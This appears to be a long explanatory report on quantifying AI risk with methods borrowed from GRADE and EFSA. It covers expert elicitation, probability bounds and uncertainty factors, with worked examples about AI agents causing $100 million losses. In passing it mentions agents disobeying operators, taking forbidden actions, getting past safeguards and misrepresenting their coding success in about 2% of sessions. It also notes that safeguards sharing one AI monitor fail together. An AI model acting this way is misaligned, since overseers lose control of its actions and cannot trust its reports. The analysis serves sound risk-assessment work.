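The team then estimated how AI would change each quantity, using two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate each quantity again, supposing that attackers had an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that historical data were too scarce to use instead.

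Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. Because the work took so long, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other scenarios, prompting it to respond as five experts with different backgrounds. The team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human ones.

Expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' answers gave a 90% range of $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. The human experts expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

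Suppose a GRADE user wanted to rate the claim that, with the AI of late 2025, expected losses from this kind of ransomware exceed $100 million a year. The judgements might be:

| Reason for rating down | In the ransomware model | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias (structure) | An attack fails if any step fails, and defenders do not respond to AI | Serious |
| Risk of bias (inputs) | No data link benchmark scores to success in real attacks | Very serious |
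| Indirectness | Hacking puzzles stand in for other skills, such as negotiating a ransom | Serious |
| Inconsistency | Human and simulated experts differ widely | Serious |
| Imprecision | The range runs from far below $100 million to far above it | Very serious |
| Selective reporting | The team published its assumptions in detail | Undetected |

The certainty is very low. Better data on one input alone would not raise it, because the team found that all four inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

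The team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so it is not surprising that AI increased the losses in most of the nine. The two decreases are also doubtful, because the team attributes them partly to the simulated experts, who often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones that had a lower average.

The human experts estimated higher losses for more capable AI, but this doesn't justify rating the evidence up for a dose-response gradient, because the gradient describes their beliefs and doesn't show that real losses rise in the same way. The experts also saw all the tasks together, in order of difficulty, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

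The evidence is even more indirect about the present, because AI models have become better at hacking. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no AI model could complete before April 2025. The model of yearly losses also has almost no bearing on the example claim. It estimates the average yearly total from many smaller losses, whereas the claim concerns one very large loss and excludes criminals who use their own agents to steal.

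### How a narrow range can mislead

The wide range in the ransomware model at least shows readers that the answer is uncertain. A narrow range can be more misleading if the equations are wrong.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and good data show that each one succeeds between 58% and 62% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the probability of success is between 0.58⁵ and 0.62⁵, or about 7% to 9%. With 1,000 attacks a year and $1 million of damage from each success, expected annual losses are between $66 million and $92 million. An assessor with a threshold of $100 million would see no imprecision, because the whole range is below the threshold.

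If attackers can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds about 84% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 38% to 46% of the time. Expected losses are then between $379 million and $459 million. This range and the one without retries are both narrow, but they lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

More data on the success rate of single attempts would narrow both ranges but would not show which structure was right. Varying the inputs would not reveal the problem either, because every run would use the same equations. Assessors need to run the model with each plausible structure and report all the results. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a technique during an attack, so each expert has to allow for repeated attempts in their head, and two experts who agree about the facts could still give different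 numbers.

Agreement between simulated experts can create the same false impression of precision. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of AI models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 human AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% gave estimates between 0% and 70%. The AI models may agree because they learned from similar text, in which case a hundred of them would provide little more evidence than one. Murray and colleagues also found less variation among their simulated experts than among the human ones, and suspect that the five personas were too similar.

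### Rating models that nobody can validate

The best test of a model is whether its predictions come true. Nobody can test a model of the example claim this way before 2030, so assessors have to decide whether they could ever rate the model's evidence above very low certainty.

The argument for a strict limit is that good inputs do not make up for a wrong structure, as in the five-step attack, and that only outcomes can show whether the structure is right. Egger and colleagues support part of this argument, saying that guideline panels should not base recommendations on inadequately validated models.

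However, they also propose that modelling studies start at low certainty and can move up or down. In their survey of 151 modellers, guideline developers and other experts, 60% thought that models could sometimes provide the same level of evidence as empirical research. Brozek and colleagues set no fixed starting level and treat validation as one of several influences on a model's credibility. A strict limit would also rule out high certainty in some GRADE calculations. For example, GRADE users multiply a drug's relative effect by a new group's baseline risk without first checking the result in that group. They can still have high certainty in the result because relative effects have often been similar across patient groups.

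Assessors can also check parts of a model. Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransoms in their baseline to cover all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The match is somewhat reassuring, but the check tests only the part of the model without AI, and it is partly circular because the team used records of past successful attacks to help estimate the number of attempts.

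Insurance claims could provide a better test. Resilience, a cyber insurer, reported from its claims for the first half of 2026 that AI was making familiar methods such as phishing more effective. The simulated experts had expected AI to increase losses most in the phishing scenario. But claims do not show what the losses would have been without AI, and data on the largest losses are especially scarce. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that many organisations do not publish their breaches.

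In an online discussion of the method, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building a model. The modelling team conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and said it was adding other evidence, such as cyber ranges and incident reports. A direct estimate would avoid errors in the equations, but it would also hide the experts' reasoning, whereas someone who disagrees with a model's answer can find the number that led to it.

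Permanently limiting models to a rating of very low therefore seems too strict, but modellers should have to show that their model's structure has worked on a similar problem. A model of the example claim would fail that test today. Its builders could start with smaller losses, which are more frequent, and publish a prediction of how many $1 million incidents agents will cause in 2027. If the prediction were accurate, a rating of low might be justified for $100 million incidents, provided the inputs were good enough and there was reason to think large losses arise in the same way as small ones.

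## Turning evidence into a probability range

An official who learns that the evidence for the example claim has very low certainty still doesn't know whether a $100 million loss is a remote possibility or almost as likely as not. EFSA asks its experts to estimate such probabilities from whatever evidence they have. They rarely have enough data to calculate them, so EFSA has rules for making and reporting these judgements.

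### The approximate probability scale

For judgements that do not come from a statistical analysis, Benford and colleagues recommend nine ranges:

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |
| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 99–100% | Almost certain |

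The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an IPCC author who calls an outcome "unlikely" might mean 30% or one in a million. In an EFSA opinion, "unlikely" means at least 10%, because smaller probabilities have their own terms. This lower limit matters for hazards because it means the danger can't be dismissed.

Ranges that don't overlap also let experts work by elimination. Experts who feel very uncertain can start with the whole scale, from 0% to 100%, and strike out each range that isn't credible given the evidence. This wouldn't work with the IPCC's ranges, because striking out "likely" (66–100%) would also remove "very likely" and "virtually certain".

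An assessor of the example claim might strike out everything above 66%, because an agent would have to disobey, have access to something worth $100 million and get past every safeguard, all within three years. The assessor might also strike out 0–1%, because agents already disobey their operators in real use. That leaves four ranges, which together cover 1–66%. The numbers are only an illustration, but an official could use even a range this wide, because it rules out both ignoring the loss as almost impossible and planning as if it were bound to happen.

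Experts who cannot rule out any part of the probability scale report the question as "inconclusive". EFSA's assessors may also use the word when a law requires a yes or no answer, as some do. In those cases, officials and assessors agree on how close to 0% or 100% a probability must be to count as "practical certainty". The assessors report anything in between as inconclusive. If the agreed level were 95%, they would have to describe a danger with an 80% probability in the same way as one they knew nothing about. Assessors of AI hazards should therefore publish the probability range alongside the conclusion.

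Experts may use one of the nine ranges, join several together, choose a different range such as 20–40%, or give a single number. This freedom is useful at the bottom of the scale, where "almost impossible" covers both one chance in 120 and one in a billion. A government might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster but not a one-in-120 risk. However, when assessors use one of the scale's terms, they must print its numbers next to it, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)", and they may not use the term for any other range.

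The scale is also not meant for frequencies. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of coding sessions, but it would be wrong to call such misconduct "extremely unlikely (1–5%)", because it is bound to happen over millions of sessions. An assessor could instead use the scale to state the probability that the true share of such sessions exceeds 1%.

### From a list of uncertainties to an agreed range

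Assessors first list the sources of uncertainty. They check the evidence for problems such as missing studies and imprecise measurements, and the methods for problems such as factors left out of a model. Benford and colleagues list common types of uncertainty but advise assessors not to spend long categorizing each problem.

Assessors then rank the uncertainties by their size and by how much they affect the conclusion. For the example claim, the share of sessions with misconduct matters less than how often misconduct leads to a very large loss.

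A formal expert knowledge elicitation takes a lot of time and needs a leader trained in the method. A working group can make simpler judgements in an ordinary meeting. EFSA recommends the simpler methods for ranking the uncertainties and the more formal ones for the uncertainties that most affect the conclusion. In an emergency, the group may judge everything in a single step, but its answer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

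Everyone who gives a probability needs to review the evidence first. They should also have basic training in giving probabilities, partly because overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. Some EFSA panels use a two-stage version in which each expert first gives a range alone, so that the first or most senior speaker can't sway the others. The experts then discuss their reasons and agree on one range.

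Finally, the assessors publish the evidence, the experts' names, their reasoning and their judgements, but not who gave which judgement. This lets experts change their minds without embarrassment, but it also means outsiders can't find out whose judgements turn out to be best.

### Uncertainties left out of the probability

Sometimes experts can't account for a source of uncertainty even roughly. The example claim covers whatever laws are in force until the end of 2029, and experts might be unable to judge whether governments will restrict AI agents before then. They would then state the assumption their probability depends on, as in "1–66%, if the laws on AI agents do not change". Without that condition, readers would probably think new laws would make no difference.

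The assessors also explain which part of the assessment the unquantified uncertainty affects, what causes it, why they couldn't include it and what might reduce it. They must not hint at its size by calling it "minor", "large" or "unlikely to matter". Experts who can say that new laws would make little difference have some idea of the effect, so they should revise their probability to include it. Otherwise they could influence readers with a vague word without having to defend a number.

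Assessors could exploit this rule by leaving the hardest question out of the probability and publishing a narrow range that depends on a doubtful assumption. EFSA requires them to describe the unquantified uncertainties alongside the range, even in the summary, but a hurried reader may still remember only the numbers. In their companion document, Benford and colleagues add that assessors should make clear that they don't know how likely other conditions and outcomes are.

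No probability can include problems that nobody has thought of. EFSA regards this as a limit of all scientific work, so its assessors need not mention it in every report. A reminder would still be useful in reports on AI agents, because the technology is so new.

### 52 judgements about fertiliser

Companies can make fertiliser from feathers, wool, hooves and other animal by-products. The European Commission asked EFSA whether the prescribed treatments kill enough of the germs in these materials. Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2021) used a two-stage elicitation to answer this in *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*. To meet the standard, a treatment had to reduce two test bacteria 100,000-fold and, where relevant, heat-resistant viruses 1,000-fold. Chemical treatments also had to kill 99.9% of roundworm eggs.

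The team searched the literature on how well each organism survives heat and chemicals, then summarised the evidence and its uncertainties. Eight experts, six from the working group and two from EFSA's staff, considered 52 combinations of material, treatment and organism. For each, they judged the probability that the treatment achieves the required reduction more than 99% of the time when the operator follows the instructions. The 99% allows for variation between uses of the treatment, while the probability expresses the experts' uncertainty.

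Each expert first worked alone to give a range for every combination. In an open session, a facilitator then proposed a common range calculated from the individual answers. The experts asked what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after seeing the evidence and the individual judgements and hearing the discussion, rather than simply compromising between their ranges.

The table gives the agreed ranges for six of the eight groups of materials, using the organism that was hardest to kill:

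| Material | Treatment | Organism | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 850°C for more than 2 seconds | Bacteria and parvoviruses | 99–100% |
| Feathers and down | 100°C for at least 30 minutes | Two families of bird viruses | 66–90% |
| Horns and hooves | 80°C for 60 minutes | Bacteria | 66–95% |
| Pig bristles | Boiling for 5 minutes | Parvoviruses | 33–66% |
| Pig bristles | Boiling for 60 minutes | Parvoviruses | 50–95% |
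| Hides and skins | Strong alkali for 8 hours | Roundworm eggs | 10–66% |
| Hides and skins | Strong alkali for over 8 hours, then acid for 16 hours | Roundworm eggs | 33–66% |
| Wool and hair | Strong alkali for 5 minutes | Roundworm eggs | 1–33% |
| Wool and hair | Strong alkali for 60 minutes | Roundworm eggs | 10–50% |

Ash was easy to assess because incinerators reach 850°C, and about 98°C for two seconds is enough to achieve the required reduction in the more heat-resistant of the two bacteria. Wool was much harder, partly because the law gives no treatment time, so the experts had to consider two possible times. Results also varied widely across studies of lime-treated sewage. Roundworm eggs took months to die in some studies but died within minutes in others once the temperature reached 55°C.

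The experts were free to choose ranges that are not on EFSA's scale, and they chose several, such as 50–95%. Their answers are also consistent with one another. Wherever the table shows two treatments for the same material, both ends of the range are at least as high for the longer treatment.

For feathers, EFSA's experts relied on indirect evidence because they found no data on how well duck circovirus survives heat. Thirty minutes of dry heat at 120°C had not reduced a related pig virus in human albumin, a blood protein, by the required amount. But another bird virus in chicken by-products had not survived ten minutes at 100°C. GRADE's users would probably have rated down such evidence for indirectness. EFSA's experts put the probability that the treatment works at 66–90%, so an official also knows there is a 10–34% chance that it doesn't.

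### Objections to subjective probability

When EFSA's panels tried out the draft guidance, many of their concerns were about the role of expert judgement, as Benford and colleagues report.

EFSA answers the concern that probabilities require extensive data by saying that some relevant evidence is enough, as it was for the feathers. However, readers may not be able to tell from a range how little evidence there was. According to Benford and colleagues, a range means that the experts think they would settle on a number within it if they took more time. New evidence could still move that number outside the range, so even the traveller on the unfamiliar island could honestly give a narrow one. Assessors therefore need to describe the evidence as well.

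Others called subjective judgement unscientific. EFSA replies that all judgement is subjective and that every scientific assessment needs it. Even with good data, someone has to choose the statistical model. This is true, and GRADE's ratings also depend on judgement, but that doesn't make all judgements equally reliable. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, between 66% and 90% of the statements that EFSA's experts call "likely" should turn out to be true. We could check this for fertiliser treatments in a laboratory, but there would be too few cases to check it for disasters that happen once a decade or less.

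A third objection is that numbers make judgements look too precise. EFSA replies that experts who think their ranges are too precise should adjust them. This is its weakest reply, because overconfident experts don't feel that their ranges are too narrow. Formal elicitation methods aim to counter overconfidence, but they are the most expensive, so many judgements will be made without them.

It is valid to combine probabilities from data with probabilities from judgement because the same mathematics applies to both, though some assessors also doubted this. The result can still be inaccurate if the judgement is poor.

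EFSA argues that experts should give probabilities because many decisions require someone to compare quantities. If experts refuse, the official making the decision has to guess a probability, usually with less knowledge of the subject. This argument doesn't depend on experts being very good at estimating probabilities.

### A survey of 272 experts on AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise, so each risk was assessed by between 34 and 163 experts.

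For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

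The average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity were:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
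| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 and stayed above 10% for five, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). These percentages can't be added together, because the same event could count under several risks. For example, an attack with an AI-designed weapon fits both of the first two risks.

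The intervals in the table show how uncertain the averages are, not how much the experts disagreed. An average of 21.5% could result from everyone answering about 20%, or from half answering 2% and half 41%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is. They disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Some experts thought today's systems could not have such goals, while others expected them to cause severe harm.

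EFSA's assessors would first have objected that the questions were ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have imagined different policies when asked about "pragmatic" efforts. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that specific figures would influence the answers. The questions also left unclear how much harm to attribute to AI. One expert counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as harm from dangerous capabilities. Another asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. The example claim avoids that problem because it specifies a comparison.

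The procedure also differed from EFSA's. The experts received definitions, a severity scale and, in later rounds, one another's answers and comments, partly in summaries written by AI. The study's methods section doesn't mention training in probability or a shared review of the evidence, both of which EFSA expects. The result is an average of individual answers, whereas the fertiliser experts agreed on a range.

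Some of these differences favour the survey. Eight people who have worked together for months may share the same blind spots, and junior members may not want to contradict senior ones in an open discussion. Anonymous answers from dozens of people reduce both problems. An agreed range can also hide a minority opinion, but so can an average, unless the researchers publish the individual answers.

The survey's figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that experts who are worried about AI may be more willing to take part. They find the survey's averages broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin on EFSA's scale, where a factor of ten separates 20% ("unlikely") from 2% ("extremely unlikely").

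The survey's "severe" level starts at $100 million in financial losses, the same amount as in the example claim. But the survey's probability of severe or catastrophic harm from AI systems pursuing their own goals is probably too high for the claim. The survey covers total harm over five years and includes nine kinds of harm besides financial loss, whereas the claim requires a single incident within three years. An assessor could show the survey to a panel as one piece of evidence, then ask its members about the claim itself.

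## Combining uncertain parts with probability bounds

Experts who judge the example claim in a single step have to weigh together what agents will have access to, how they will behave and how well companies will supervise them. EFSA's assessors may instead split a hard question into parts, give a probability for each and combine them by calculation. Benford and colleagues expect this to be more reliable than combining everything by judgement, though it takes more work. Splitting the question also lets people answer only the parts they know about. In a chemical assessment, toxicologists can judge how poisonous a substance is while other specialists judge how much of it people eat.

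EFSA recommends assessing the parts with the largest uncertainties separately and leaving smaller ones for the final judgement about the whole. Before they start, assessors should also decide how to combine the parts.

### The danger of assuming independence

Multiplying the probabilities of several failures can badly understate the chance that they all happen if the failures are not independent. Suppose an agent can cause a large loss only if three safeguards all fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 5% × 5% × 5%, or 1 in 8,000. But if all three safeguards use the same AI model to recognise trouble, they may all miss the same cases. The chance could then be as high as 5%, or 1 in 20, which is 400 times as high.

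Uncertainties about two things can also be dependent even when neither thing affects the other. Benford and colleagues give the example of two untested chemicals with similar structures. Neither makes the other poisonous, but someone who learned that one was poisonous would worry more about the other. They consider it very difficult to allow for such dependence by judgement alone. According to *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), assuming independence can make the range of plausible outcomes look too narrow.

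Probability bounds analysis avoids the assumption by calculating limits that hold whatever the dependence is. The simple version uses two rules that go back to George Boole (1854) and Maurice Fréchet (1935). The rules are also used to assess software reliability, which partly inspired *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole--Frechet Bounds* (2025), a mathematical paper on more general versions.

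### Two rules

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. One event happens in 10 of them and another happens in 5. If the two never happen together, at least one of them happens in 15 futures. If the second only ever happens alongside the first, at least one happens in just 10. No arrangement gives more than 15, which is the first rule:

> The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

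The second rule is that the probability of all the events happening is at most the smallest of their individual probabilities. In the same 100 futures, both events can happen together in at most 5, because the second event happens in only 5.

The lower limit follows from the first rule. Suppose three things have probabilities of 90%, 95% and 80%, so the chances that they don't happen are 10%, 5% and 20%. The probability that at least one doesn't happen is at most the sum of these, 35%. All three must therefore happen with a probability of at least 65%. For *n* things with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives:

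> Smallest of p₁, …, pₙ ≥ probability that all happen ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

In the example, the lower limit is 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.80 − 2 = 0.65. If the formula gives a negative number, the lower limit is zero. Assessors who have ranges instead of single probabilities use the bottom of each range to calculate the lower limit and the top to calculate the upper limit.

Nobody can tighten these limits without some information about dependence, because there is always an arrangement of futures that reaches them.

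### Combining amounts

The first rule also works for amounts. In an example from Benford and colleagues, assessors estimate a person's daily intake of a substance by multiplying its concentration in food by the amount of food eaten each day. Experts judge that the concentration has less than a 10% probability of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and that consumption has less than a 5% probability of exceeding 0.2 kg a day.

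Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of the two exceeds its limit, and the probability of that is less than 10% + 5% = 15%. The experts did not have to specify how the two depend on each other, or how likely any other concentration was.

The true probability may be much lower than 15%. For example, a concentration of 12 mg/kg is over the limit, but someone who eats only 0.1 kg of that food a day takes in 1.2 mg. Assuming independence would have changed the answer only slightly, to 14.5%. In this case, most of the lost precision comes from knowing only one point on each scale.

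The method requires a result that always rises when an input rises, but assessors can reverse an input that has the opposite effect. Benford and colleagues show this with melamine, an industrial chemical that contaminated Chinese milk powder. They estimate the worst-case daily dose for one-year-olds who eat chocolate made with the powder. A lighter child gets a larger dose per kilogram of body weight, so they use the probability that the lowest body weight is *below* 5.6 kg, which is at most 2%. The limits for the other inputs are 3.5% for the concentration of melamine, 2% for the share of milk powder in the chocolate and 2.5% for the amount eaten. The probability that the worst-case dose exceeds 18.8 mg per kilogram of body weight is therefore at most 10%.

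### Nine pairs of experts

Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2024), in *Risks for animal and human health*, used probability bounds to assess the risks of polychlorinated naphthalenes. These chemicals, which persist in the environment, went into cable insulation and wood preservatives until about 1980. The panel concentrated on those with six chlorine atoms because it had very little data on the rest.

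The panel started from a dose that lowered the number of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, in rats. The dose was 0.05 mg, or 50 million picograms, per kilogram of body weight per day. The margin of exposure is this dose divided by people's intake, and the panel considered a margin of 2,000 large enough. Its highest estimates of intake were about 30 picograms per kilogram for the general population and 559 for breast-fed infants, so both margins were far above 2,000.

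But the data were poor. The measurements in food came from only three countries, nobody had studied long-term effects or cancer, and the key rat study used only females. Three exposure experts therefore each gave a level that they were 95% sure the true highest intake would not exceed. Their answers were 43, 60 and 70 picograms excluding breast-fed infants, and 500, 800 and 900 including them. Three toxicologists each chose an extra factor by which to divide the rat dose, 2.5, 5 and 10, so that they were at least 90% sure the resulting dose was low enough to be protective.

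The panel did not average these answers. It repeated the calculation with each expert's judgement, pairing every exposure expert with every toxicologist. The table uses their figures, including breast-fed infants, to work out how many times larger the margin is than it needs to be:

| Limit on intake (picograms per kg per day) | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
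| 800 | 125 | 63 | 31 |
| 900 | 111 | 56 | 28 |

The bottom right cell combines the judgments of the two most cautious experts. Dividing 50 million by 900 gives a margin of about 56,000, which is 28 times the required 2,000. The 2,000 includes a factor of 10 for gaps in the toxicity data, so the requirement is lower in the other two columns. All nine pairs lead to the same conclusion, so there was no need to settle which expert was right.

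For each pair, the probability that at least one of the two limits is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. That leaves at least an 85% probability that the margin is as large as the table shows. Schrenk and colleagues concluded with at least 99% certainty that these chemicals in food do not raise a health concern. They couldn't have reached that figure with the first rule alone, and also had to judge that the margins were too large for the remaining uncertainties to matter. This seems reasonable, since even the most cautious pair could be wrong by a factor of 20 without changing the conclusion.

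However, the 99% does not cover damage to genes, because the panel had too little information to quantify that uncertainty.

### The example claim in three parts

Assessors can split the example claim into its three conditions: access, a harmful action and a failure to stop it. They can ask experts about each part on its own, or on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. The ranges in this table are invented:

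| Part | Asked on its own | Asked conditionally | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Will any agent have enough access to cause a $100 million loss? | The same question | 90–95% |
| Harmful action | Will any agent be prone to forbidden actions on that scale, whatever its access? | If some agents have that access, will any of them attempt such an action? | 33–66% |
| Failure to stop it | Will any agent's safeguards be too weak to stop such an action, whether or not it attempts one? | If agents do attempt it, will at least one of them succeed? | 10–33% |

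Suppose first that the experts answered each question on its own. The claim can't be more probable than its least probable part, so its probability is at most 33%. The lower limit is zero because 0.90 + 0.33 + 0.10 − 2 is negative, which gives a range of 0–33%.

The range is so wide because the experts' answers don't establish how often the three conditions occur together. At the top of each range, agents have the access in 95 of 100 imagined futures, some agents are prone to the harmful actions in 66, and some safeguards are too weak in 33. Badly behaved agents might have access in all 33 futures with weak safeguards, perhaps because companies in a hurry neglect both training and supervision. The claim could then come true in all 33. But those 33 futures might instead all be among the 34 in which no agent is prone to such actions, perhaps because companies relax their supervision only when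 agents behave well. The claim would then come true in none of the 100 futures.

Now suppose the experts gave the same ranges in answer to the conditional questions. Assessors can multiply these:

> Lower end: 0.90 × 0.33 × 0.10 ≈ 3%
>
> Upper end: 0.95 × 0.66 × 0.33 ≈ 21%

This doesn't assume independence, because the experts have already allowed for dependence in their answers. To answer the last question, an expert has to imagine a future where agents with access are attempting something very harmful. The expert should give weak safeguards a higher probability than in general if such futures tend to have careless operators, and a lower one if operators would have tightened their supervision after earlier incidents. Real experts would therefore rarely give the same ranges to both sets of questions. The example uses the same ranges only to show how much the result depends on the wording.

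Multiplying the answers to the stand-alone questions would also give 3–21%, but it would assume without justification that the three parts were independent. A reader can't tell the valid calculation from the invalid one from the numbers alone, so assessors need to publish the exact questions.

Conditional questions ask experts to imagine a future in detail, sometimes one they think improbable, and small errors in their answers accumulate when there are many steps. If the right answer to each of ten conditional questions is 90% but the experts say 80% each time, the product is 11% instead of 35%. This is a good reason to use three parts rather than ten.

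### What the width tells an official

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If an official would require insurance for AI agents only when the claim is at least 50% probable, a range of 0–33% is enough to decide against requiring it, because the whole range is below 50%. If the threshold is 2%, a range of 0–33% is too wide, but 3–21% is enough because all of it is above 2%. Neither range is enough if the threshold is 10%, because both include values above and below it.

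The parts also show which research would help most. The upper end of the conditional range is about seven times the lower end. Uncertainty about safeguards contributes a factor of 3.3 to this, uncertainty about harmful actions a factor of 2, and uncertainty about access almost nothing, so testing safeguards would narrow the range most. If tests showed that the last probability was between 10% and 15%, the range would shrink from 3–21% to about 3–9%, and the official with the 10% threshold could decide.

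With the stand-alone questions, better evidence on each part might not help much. Even if the experts knew that the three probabilities were exactly 92%, 50% and 20%, the combined probability could still be anywhere from 0% to 20%. To raise the lower limit, they would need to learn how often the three parts occur together.

Assessors may already have other information, though. In the previous section, an assessor who judged the claim in one step gave it a probability of 1–66%. If the same assessor also accepts 0–33% from the parts, the probability must lie in both ranges, which leaves 1–33%.

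### When the bounds are too wide

The bounds widen quickly as the number of parts grows. If a conclusion depends on ten things, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The first rule has the same weakness, since the upper limit for twenty separate 5% risks is 100%.

This also happens in real assessments, such as EFSA's 2024 opinion on a group of flame retardants, *Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food*, which used the same method as the naphthalenes opinion. The threshold for concern was a margin of 25. For every age group and survey, the bounds on the margin fell on both sides of 25, so they could not show whether there was a concern. The only exception was one estimate for infants whose intake was zero.

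Assessors in this position can first ask the experts about different values. In the intake example, they might ask for the probability that the concentration exceeds 20 mg/kg instead of 10. Benford and colleagues accept this as long as each answer is a genuine judgement and the answers don't contradict one another. Assessors can also merge parts that are strongly linked and ask for one probability that covers both.

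If that isn't enough, EFSA advises using full probability distributions, which show how likely every possible value is. EFSA did this in its 2020 assessment of pesticides that affect the thyroid, *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*. For one group of uncertainties, the experts gave a 40% probability that resolving them would reduce the estimated margin, and a 10% probability that it would raise the margin by more than half. The assessors fitted curves to these and similar answers, then combined the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each curve and records the results.

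A simulation gives a more precise answer than probability bounds, but the experts have to supply much more information, and the assessors have to specify any dependence that the bounds let them ignore. For the example claim, nobody has data on how access, behaviour and supervision vary together, so a simulation would depend on guesses about this, as the conditional questions do.

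## Using default factors when data are missing

EFSA's fertiliser experts judged 52 combinations of material, treatment and organism one by one. Regulators with thousands of chemicals to assess cannot do this for each one, so they use standard numbers where data are missing. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, distinguish two kinds. A default value is a typical figure, such as 70 kg for an adult's weight in the European Union. An assessment factor, which they call an uncertainty factor, is a number by which assessors divide a dose, and it tends to err on the side of caution.

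### How 100 became the standard factor

Toxicologists often start from the no-effect level, the highest dose at which they saw no harm in animals. In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing it by 100 to get a safe dose for people. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) calls the number arbitrary. A United Nations expert committee on food additives also called it arbitrary in 1957, but thought it adequate "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The margin had to allow for illness, differences between species, errors in estimating what people eat, and additives that are more harmful together than apart.

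Toxicologists split the default factor of 100 into two factors of ten only in the 1970s and early 1980s. The first assumes that people may be ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and the second that some people may be ten times as sensitive as the average person. The total was still 100, but the split left no allowance for harmful combinations of chemicals.

In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick divided each ten again. One part was for toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a substance) and the other for toxicodynamics (what the substance does to the body). The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a modified version a year later:

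| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Between one person and another | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

Renwick chose values that multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" The scheme is useful in practice because assessors can replace one part when they have data on it. In the bisphenol A assessment, EFSA's panel had already converted the mouse dose into a human one, so it needed a factor of only 2.5 for the difference between species. Similarly, the panel required a margin of 25 for flame retardants because it worked with the amount that builds up in the body, which made the factor of 4 unnecessary.

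### From a rat study to a daily intake

Assessors often need further factors because the animal study was too short or found harm at every dose. For a study of about 90 days instead of most of a rat's life, Bennekou and colleagues recommend dividing by 2. If even the lowest dose caused harm, they recommend dividing by the spacing between the doses. They prefer to avoid this second factor by fitting a curve to the results to estimate the dose that causes an effect of a chosen size.

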